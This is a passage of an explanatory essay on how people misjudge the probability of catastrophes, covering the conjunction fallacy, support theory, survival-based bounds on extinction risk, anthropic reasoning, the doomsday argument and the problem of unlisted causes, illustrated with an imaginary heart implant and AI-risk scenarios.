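
This is the conjunction rule, and people who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

Finding a real fault in the implant can reasonably raise someone's estimate of the probability of a disaster. But at any given time, the probability they give to a disaster caused by that fault should be no higher than the probability they give to a disaster from any cause.

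### Why a named cause raises the estimate

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about disasters that might happen the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers, were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though the first question also covered floods caused by hurricanes, burst dams and anything else.

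Experts did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, the two psychologists questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

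Each forecaster saw only one version of the question. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group therefore can't have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion. But it also means that no individual forecaster rated an invasion and a suspension together as more likely than a suspension alone. Reading about Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been about right. The United States and the Soviet Union did not suspend relations in 1983, but one year's outcome is almost no evidence about probabilities this small.

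People can judge a detailed statement more probable than a simpler one even when they see both at once. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% of the students chose it. When the man over 55 was a different person, the share fell to 29%. Most students seem to have chosen the wrong answer because age helps to explain heart attacks.

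To test whether people had misunderstood the word "probable", the experimenters avoided it and had 125 students bet on sequences of die rolls for a real $25. Of these students, 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter one also on offer, even though the longer one could win only if the shorter one did too.

Another problem concerned a smuggler under police investigation. Students ranked several things the police might conclude about him, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When a second version added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", the share rose to 50%. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a cause tends to raise the estimated probability when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader at once.

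A scenario in which a solar flare stops people's implants and kills them would surprise most listeners, and solar flares are real. But the flare explains the deaths only if the listener doesn't ask how it would affect a device five centimetres across. An engineered pandemic explains mass death much better, though it would surprise few people who follow the debate about AI.

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, found a similar pattern when they asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, people would pay about $14 for a policy covering death from terrorism and about $12 for one covering death from any cause. A greater dread of terrorism would not explain this result, because the any-cause policy also pays out after an attack. The purchases were hypothetical, but the paper also gives examples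 from real insurance markets that suggest the same errors.

### What people leave out of "everything else"

If naming a cause raises the probability people give it, they should give less to the residual class, whose causes are unnamed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that will not start. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems".

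People who saw the whole tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics noticed more of what was missing, but even they raised the entry by only about half as much as they should have. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two.

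Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three reasons people might give too little probability to "all other" causes when a fault tree leaves some out. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other" covers, or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Such trust would be fairly reasonable for a tree of reasons a car won't start, since mechanics have seen thousands of such cars, but no one who lists the causes of human extinction has comparable experience.

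Doctors also make the mistake of giving a set of possibilities a higher probability when more of its members are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Doctors with the long list gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from those with the short list.

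The doctors with the short list may have forgotten about appendicitis, but forgetting can't explain the results of a study at Tel Aviv University. In that study, 52 physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than that. Any doctor would know that these outcomes cover every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to 164%, because each group gave too high a probability to the outcome it was asked about.

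A longer list can also change medical decisions. Medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

Insurers have made a comparable mistake with their own money. Until the 1930s, property policies in the United States covered only the causes they listed. Insurers then moved to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause except those they exclude by name. These policies did not exclude terrorism. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that insurers charged almost nothing for covering it and held no reserves against rare, very large losses from unnamed causes. Yet actuaries usually recommend a much higher premium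 when they lack the data to estimate a risk. In 1993, a bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage, but the policies did not change.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers and the companies that insure them most of $40 billion. Afterwards many insurers excluded terrorism or covered it only at very high prices. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers had treated any risk below a certain probability as if it were zero, until the attacks made them notice this one. The old price was probably too low, but the new one isn't necessarily right, because insurers learned much more from the attacks about how large a loss could be than about how often to expect one.

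People can struggle to imagine disasters worse than those they have experienced, even when they know the cause. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. Extinction is an extreme case because no one can have experienced it.

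### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered one explanation for both the inflated causes and the neglected remainder. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If *A* is the description someone is judging and *B* is the alternative, the judged probability is

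s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*)).

Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. This generally increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had missed and draws attention to those they had barely considered.

In the implant example, with invented numbers, a person asked about "an implant disaster" finds 5 units of support for it and 95 for "no disaster", so they answer 5%. Another person is asked about "a disaster caused by a battery fault, a bad software update, a hacker, a solar flare or anything else". They find 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3 units of support for the five parts, which add up to 12. With 95 units still supporting "no disaster", their answer is 12 / (12 + 95), or about 11%.

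The alternative, "no disaster", can be unpacked too. It includes futures in which the devices work as intended, doctors find and repair a fault, or one maker's model fails while the others keep working. Suppose spelling these out raises the support for "no disaster" from 95 to 145.

| | "No disaster" left whole | "No disaster" unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| "Disaster" left whole | 5% | 3.3% |
| "Disaster" unpacked | 11% | 7.6% |

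All four answers are about the same implant. An opponent of the device can reach 11% and its manufacturer 3.3% without either saying anything false.

The theory predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and to its simple opposite will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students and the heart attack patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. This also rules out the idea that people overestimate whatever someone asks them about, because then the total would have been well above 100%.

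In later experiments, reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. They extended the theory to allow for both. The simple formula therefore describes many judgments well, but not all of them.

### When detail lowers the estimate

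Long lists do not always make an outcome seem more likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then asked them to show how likely this felt on an unnumbered slider, which recorded answers from 0 to 100. The analysis covered 376 people.

| What people read besides the 58% total | Average position on the slider |
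|---|---|
| One kind of flea spreads the infection | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea spread it | 61 |
| Seven kinds spread it, each with its own probability | 48 |

Listing the fleas without probabilities raised people's sense of danger, as support theory predicts. Giving each flea its own small probability lowered it, even though everybody could read the total. In another experiment by Karmarkar and Kupor, participants read that a drug caused headaches in 70% of patients by one route. Those who also read about a second route, which affected a further 0.001%, rated a headache as less likely than the others did, though its probability was very slightly higher. The researchers think people form an impression closer to an average of the numbers than to their sum.

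The slider measured how likely the outcome felt, and people asked for a percentage might have just copied the 58%. The result still matters for anyone listing possible catastrophes. Naming ten routes may alarm readers, but adding an honest estimate of "about 1%" to each may leave them calmer than seeing only the 10% total.

Karmarkar and Kupor cite 2004 work by Steven Sloman and colleagues in which unpacking lowered the estimate when the examples were unusual, such as rare diseases in a question about deaths from disease in general. People seem to judge the whole category by the examples they are shown. A solar flare is an unusual way for a heart implant to fail, so mentioning one may make the danger seem less likely than giving no example would. Pinker's reaction to the drones may be similar.

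Counting helps people avoid the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Only about a quarter of the answers gave the second group the larger number, compared with about 65% when the question asked for percentages. A person thinking about 100 men can see that the second group is part of the first. Forecasters could similarly imagine 100 possible futures with AI, but they would have to invent those futures, and the vivid ones would come to mind most easily.

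### Scenarios about AI

None of the experiments above involved AI. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments on how headlines about AI affect people's concerns, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but they were still more worried about present harms.

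Warnings about AI can therefore change people's opinions, but this doesn't isolate the effect of a mechanism, because the groups read about different outcomes. A closer test would give every group the same outcome, such as AI killing every human by 2100. One group would read only that statement, a second would also read that the cause was an engineered pandemic, and a third that it was microscopic machines. If the second group gave a higher probability than the first, the conjunction fallacy would apply to this subject too. The commenter who found that pandemics persuaded sceptics better than nanotechnology was in effect making an informal comparison of the last two groups.

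Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* advises readers to count the details that futurists attach to their predictions. That advice also applies to his own stories of diamondoid bacteria and Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the fallacy by offering Sable only as an illustration, but readers may not treat it that way after reading a long chapter about it.

### Inflated routes and neglected remainders

Both sides of the argument about unknown mechanisms can use this research. A sceptic can say that someone who warns of such a catastrophe has set the probability too high because a vivid example, used in place of the unknown mechanism, inflated it. The person giving the warning can reply that most people's estimates are too low because they neglect causes nobody has named. Both tendencies are real, but that doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

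The speaker in the earlier example puts the chance of an implant disaster at 20%, with 15 points for flares and 5 for everything else. If vividness doubled the figure for flares and neglect halved the remainder, the corrected total is 7.5 + 10, or 17.5%, so the speaker was slightly too worried. But if vividness raised the figure for flares by only a quarter, and neglect cut the remainder to a quarter of what it should be, the corrected total is 12 + 20, or 32%. The experiments don't establish which correction applies to the implant, because the size of each bias varies with the topic, the wording and the people answering.

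Researchers can tell which estimates are wrong only when they have records to compare them with. Redelmeier and colleagues could look up what happens to patients after a heart attack, and they found that all four groups of physicians had overestimated the probability of the outcome they were given. A garage could keep records of why cars fail to start. No such records exist for an implant nobody has built or an AI more capable than any human.

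Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For the implant, an assessor would compare the flare with other specific faults, and describe the ways a disaster might be averted as carefully as the ways it might happen. That should reduce the advantage of whichever story someone told first. It helps much less with causes that nobody has thought of, because an assessor can't unpack "everything else" without knowing what is in it.

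## What humanity's survival so far says about all causes together

Humanity's survival so far puts a limit on how dangerous all causes of extinction can be together, including those nobody has thought of. People have lived with every natural hazard, known or unknown, for some 200,000 years. If the combined danger had been high, they would probably have died out long ago. This reasoning requires knowing when the danger began, but not the mechanism behind it.

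### A limit from 200,000 years

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year, and call it *m*. The chance of surviving *T* years is then about

e^(−*mT*),

where e is roughly 2.718. Rearranging the formula gives the yearly risk at which people would have had a chance *p* of surviving that long:

*m* = −ln(*p*) / *T*.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to estimate limits on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Their chance of lasting that long would have been 10% if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. The true yearly risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% per century) and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 (about 0.7%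 per century).

Older starting points give tighter limits:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
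| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row is less convincing than it looks, because the genus *Homo* needed only one species to survive, and several others died out during those two million years.

The 10% is the chance that people would have survived if the risk was that high. The chance that the risk was that high, given that people survived, also depends on what someone believed beforehand. For someone who thinks the yearly risk is either 1 in 87,000 or practically zero, the record of survival would lower a 50% credence in the higher risk to 9%, and a 90% credence to 47%.

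The method also assumes that people today face natural risks no greater than their ancestors did. If the risk varied in the past, the limit still applies to its average over the period. But aircraft can now carry a disease to every continent in a day, so even a natural hazard may have become more dangerous.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other records. The highest rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, because one estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, far more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. But people lived through the largest eruption of the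 past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

### What eighty years can rule out

Nuclear weapons are about 80 years old. With *T* = 80, a yearly risk of almost 3% gives a 10% chance of survival, so eighty years without a disaster is not enough to confidently rule out a risk that high. At that rate, humanity would have about a 6% chance of surviving the next century. If everyone had received the imaginary heart implant four years ago, the same 10% standard would allow a risk of 44% a year.

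The assumption of constant risk also fits technologies poorly. A fault in the implant can't kill most of humanity while only one person in a hundred has it, so those years shouldn't count towards the record. Years of safe use of weak AI systems are likewise poor evidence about the safety of much stronger ones.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the limited evidence suggests that human-made extinction risks exceed their upper limit for natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times the annual risk of 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider almost impossible for natural causes. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, but the latter would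 have to be several times too high to change the comparison.

A solar flare can be both an old hazard and part of a new one. The Sun has flared throughout human history, so the 200,000-year record covers every way a flare might kill people directly, including ways that no one has identified. It doesn't cover what a flare might do to people through their equipment. Electricity grids are less than 150 years old, and the implant is newer still. If a once-in-a-century storm would stop every implant, the carriers would still have a 90% chance of getting through the first ten years without one, and they might take those years as proof that the device was safe. Measurements of past solar storms show how often the trigger comes, but finding out whether the implant has the flaw requires an inspection.

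The old limit can still be used to question a claim about a new weakness. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss the claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity. For that to be true, modern conditions must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be under the most cautious limit, and at least 870 times under the least cautious. Similarly, if someone gives the same figure for a flare, nearly all of that danger must come from the implant, so they should be able to explain how the implant makes flares so much deadlier.

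### Only survivors can look back

Some researchers think humanity's survival so far is flawed evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody could have observed a past in which humanity died out. The same flaw would affect a study of ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because the study included only people who had survived.

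Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that humanity's survival doesn't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because observers will always find that their own planet has escaped so far. They therefore looked for evidence that this selection effect could not distort. If something had turned Mars into a black hole, people would still be here to notice its pull on the other planets, so finding all the planets from Mercury to Neptune intact is evidence that such events are rare.

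Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence. Empty space would drop into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because its light would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the fact that the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached their part of space, and few would live on one that formed as late as the Earth. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such a catastrophe strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years.

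The physicist Adrian Kent found a gap in the argument. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), he pointed out that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet. Early and late planets are therefore equally likely to survive their first few billion years, so the Earth's late formation doesn't show how often asteroids destroy planets. This criticism doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because no planet could form later in a region it had destroyed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

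Their result also applies to particle accelerators. Before an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State began colliding heavy atoms, some people feared that it might set off vacuum decay or create a black hole. According to a report by physicists for the laboratory, cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least a thousand times as often. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. This kind of argument uses nature's record over billions of years as evidence about a new machine, provided that the machine only repeats what nature already does. It covers unknown mechanisms as well as known ones. It can't be applied to an implant or an AI system, because neither has a natural counterpart with such a record.

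Kent disputed the figure. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the natural risk is only ten times the risk from the accelerator. Kent also doubted that a risk of one in a trillion is reassuring when the loss would include every future generation.

### The anthropic shadow and its critics

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the objection to cover disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. The shadow is the set of histories that left no later observers to see them. According to the paper, people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen.

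Their example is a huge eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in each period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Periods with an eruption mostly end the story. Among periods that humanity survives, the share with an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

Survivors who study the rocks will therefore tend to find about one eruption in every eleven periods. The true rate is 5.5 times higher.

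Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues it leaves out half the evidence. If eruptions happened in every second period, humanity would almost certainly not have lasted long enough to study the rocks. Suppose eleven periods have passed with one eruption, which people survived. The probability of that history is about 0.05% if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, and about 3.9%, or 72 times as high, if the chance is 1/11. The survivors should therefore think the rate is close to what they observe, just as a person who sees one head in eleven tosses should suspect a biased coin.

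To answer the worry about selection, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history. Eruptions on Earth can't affect whether Jill exists, so she can treat the planet's long survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human called Jack knows the same facts, and also knows that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that extra knowledge should change Jack's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. On this view, humanity differs from the ten centenarians because nobody went looking for a species that had survived.

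*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* similarly argues that surviving the Cold War is evidence of a lower extinction risk, despite the objection that nobody would be here to discuss the other outcome. It supposes that a cold war carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and that both were equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving was 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. Both of the main rules for reasoning about one's own existence give these odds.

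Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the anthropic shadow could distort their limits, assuming that humans need some time to become capable of studying their own past. Their simplest model treats this development as a chance event, and the limits rise by less than a factor of two even if the event is extremely slow to happen. This is because, if extinction were a constant threat, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would be those that developed unusually fast, so their histories would be short. Humanity's survival record becomes useless as evidence only if the development takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

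Thomas thinks even this small correction is a mistake, because it takes for granted that humans survived long enough to study their past, when that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. If Thomas is right, the limits in the table need no correction. If the shadow is real but behaves as in the simplest model, the yearly limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. Natural extinction is not a pressing danger in either case. The correction also makes no difference for new technologies, because their records are too short.

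### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have other methods for events that have not happened yet. The oldest is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next trial at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose engineers test 80 implants and none fails. If they considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the tests, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/82, or about 1.2%. Laplace applied the same rule to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he put the odds that the Sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He meant the rule for people who do not know the mechanism, and added that anyone who understood what makes the Sun rise would be far more confident.

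For extinction, the trials would have to be years, and the result depends on when the counting starts. Eighty years of nuclear weapons without extinction give a 1.2% chance for next year, while 200,000 years of human history give 1 in 200,002. The rule gives no way to choose between these counts. Its starting assumption is also absurd here. Before any trials, the formula gives 1/2, which implies an even chance of extinction within a year of the implant going on sale, or within a day if the trials are days. With ordinary failures, a bad starting assumption soon stops mattering because engineers see some implants fail and others work, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to correct the estimate.

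The Good–Turing estimate deals with *kinds* of event that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at

*N*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *N*₁ is the number whose kind has appeared exactly once.

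Suppose a garage has recorded why 200 cars would not start, and six of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next car has a cause the garage has never seen is about 6/200, or 3%. To see why, suppose you take out one of the 200 records at random. The chance that its cause appears in none of the other records is 6/200, and the next car is in much the same position as that record. The mechanics can therefore use their records to estimate the probability of "all other problems" without having to imagine what those problems are.

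The estimate can't be used for extinction because there are no observations, so *N* and *N*₁ are both zero and 0/0 is undefined. One could instead count great disasters that people survived, but the answer would depend on how finely one sorted them. In a hypothetical list of 40 disasters, perhaps two are the only one of their kind if all pandemics count as one kind, which gives 5%. If each germ counts as a separate kind, there might be 20, which gives 50%. Even a reliable figure would be the chance that the next great disaster has a new cause, not the chance that it kills everyone. The method also assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones, which is not a reasonable assumption when people keep inventing new technologies.

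### The doomsday argument

Laplace's rule also applies to longer periods. After *n* safe years, it gives a chance of about one half that at least *n* more will follow. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived nearly the same rule from a different argument.

In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that he had come at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall during the middle half of its life (Gott 1997, *A grim reckoning*). In that case it would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third and three times its age at the time. It came down 20 years after his visit. Raising the confidence from 50% to 95% widens the range to between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

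Gott tested the 95% version on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his method appeared in *Nature* in 1993. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted limits. But the test was easy to pass because the limits are so wide. A show that had already run for 757 days, for example, was predicted to run for between 19 more days and 81 more years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. A person who walks in on a film at a random moment has an even chance of arriving in the second half. But if they know the film lasts 90 minutes and learn that it began an hour ago, they know half an hour remains, and the randomness of their arrival no longer matters. In general, once someone knows the age, their prediction should depend on what they know about how long such things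 last. Caves would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. That hardly describes humanity, since biologists know roughly how long mammal species last and engineers know when people invented each of the newer dangers.

Brandon Carter, another astrophysicist, had thought of a related argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print. Their version, known as the doomsday argument, counts people instead of years. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets it out with numbers. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the total will eventually be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion. If each person is equally likely to have any place in the order of births, then a place as early as ours is a thousand times more probable in the short history than in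 the long one. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had given the short history a credence of 5% should raise it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%.

This calculation doesn't include any hazard or mechanism, so its conclusion need not involve a disaster. Carter notes in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007) that a gentle, controlled fall in population would also keep the total number of births low.

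The main objection is that a person is more likely to exist at all if more people exist. The long history contains a thousand times as many people, so finding oneself alive favours it by a factor of a thousand. This exactly cancels the argument and returns the credence to 5%. Olum illustrates the dispute with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and on tails, a thousand. Leslie says that someone who finds themselves in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% sure of heads. Olum says 50%, because there are ten ways to be in those rooms whichever way the coin lands.

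Olum adds that the doomsday argument would give people strange powers. Suppose astronomers think a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does. An explosion would then lead to a vast future population, in which people alive today would be improbably early. By the doomsday argument, they should conclude that the star will probably not explode, even though their plans can't affect whether it does.

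Bostrom has pointed out that the objection has an odd consequence of its own. If two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well but one allows a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who accepted the objection would be almost certain of that theory without doing an experiment. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, tries to avoid both problems by starting from the principle that people's confidence in an event should usually match its chance, if they know it. If the star has a 90% chance of exploding, they should be 90% confident that it will, however many people would be born afterwards. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a universe with many civilisations and finds that, on many reasonable starting assumptions, the doomsday argument then supports only mild pessimism. There is still no settled rule for reasoning from one's own existence, and *On the foundations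 of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another.

Even someone who fully accepts the doomsday argument needs a starting probability of early extinction from some other source. The argument multiplies the odds by a thousand, so a person who starts at 5% ends at 98%, but one who starts at 1 in 100,000 ends at about 1%.

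## Why probability theory fixes no number for an unlisted cause

Like the doomsday argument, Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability from somewhere else. Probability theory only constrains how probabilities fit together. It starts from a list of non-overlapping possibilities that covers everything that could happen, and requires their probabilities to add up to 1. A cause nobody has thought of is not on the list.

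The British statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading defender of probability as degree of belief, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and he thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

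Suppose the implant's engineers give 92% to "harmless", 5% to a lethal battery fault and 3% to a lethal software fault. These add up to 100%, so any other kind of fault has a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of zero to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

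The engineers can follow Cromwell's rule by adding a residual class, "lethal for some other reason", and moving a little probability to it from the other entries. But the rule doesn't determine how much to move.

### An entry with no contents

Abner Shimony, the philosopher who introduced the catch-all hypothesis in 1970, suggested giving it no number. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon explained the difficulty with the example of nineteenth-century physicists choosing between particle and wave theories of light. Both theories might have been wrong, so a complete list needed a catch-all entry, "neither". To use Bayes' theorem, the physicists would have had to know both how probable "neither" was and how probable their observations were if neither theory was true. But "neither" includes every theory that later physicists would invent, so estimating the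 second probability would have meant guessing the future of science.

The implant's engineers have the same problem when they search for a fault and find nothing. To judge how strongly this counts as evidence of safety, they need the chance that their search would miss the mechanism if the implant were lethal. They can measure this chance for familiar faults by planting some in test devices and counting how many the inspectors miss, but they can't do the same for a fault that nobody has thought of.

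Salmon's solution was to compare only the named theories. For a battery fault *B*, a software fault *S* and some evidence *E*,

P(*B* | *E*) / P(*S* | *E*) = [P(*B*) / P(*S*)] × [P(*E* | *B*) / P(*E* | *S*)].

This formula does not include the residual class, so the engineers can tell which of the two faults is more likely without estimating it. Salmon's method works well for scientists choosing between theories, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the probability of an unlisted cause, because it leaves that probability out.

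The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* applies his argument to reasoning by elimination, in which people rule out one theory after another and accept the last one left. If there are plausible theories that nobody has thought of, the last one left may be wrong.

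Suppose the engineers start with 90% for "harmless", 5% for the battery, 3% for the software and 2% for the residual class. They then prove that the battery and the software are safe, with tests that reveal nothing about other faults. "Harmless" rises to 90/92, or 97.8%, and the residual class rises slightly to 2.2%. The total chance of a lethal implant falls from 10% to 2.2%, so the tests were worth doing. But all of the remaining danger is now in the residual class, which the engineers know least about, and that 2.2% still depends on the 2% they guessed at the start.

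### Equal shares depend on the list

An assessor with no idea which cause is likelier might give every cause the same probability. Suppose the implant has killed its carriers, and investigators want the probability that the cause was one they had not named.

| How the investigators divide the causes | Share for unlisted causes |
|---|---|
| Listed; unlisted | 1/2 |
| Battery; software; unlisted | 1/3 |
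| Battery; software; hacker; solar flare; unlisted | 1/5 |
| Battery; software; unlisted fault inside the device; unlisted event outside it | 1/2 |

The investigators know equally little in every row, but the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Philosophers call this partition dependence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show how it affects a growing list of hypotheses. If *N* hypotheses share the probability equally, each has 1/*N*, and adding another lowers each share to 1/(*N* + 1).

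Giving every cause an equal share of the probability makes sense for a die because its six faces have the same size and shape, which is a physical reason to treat them alike. Nobody can offer such a reason for "software" and "everything we haven't thought of", so the rule itself is at fault here. Test subjects who saw a shorter fault tree made a different mistake when they gave too little to "all other problems", because theirs was a habit that better information could correct.

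### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

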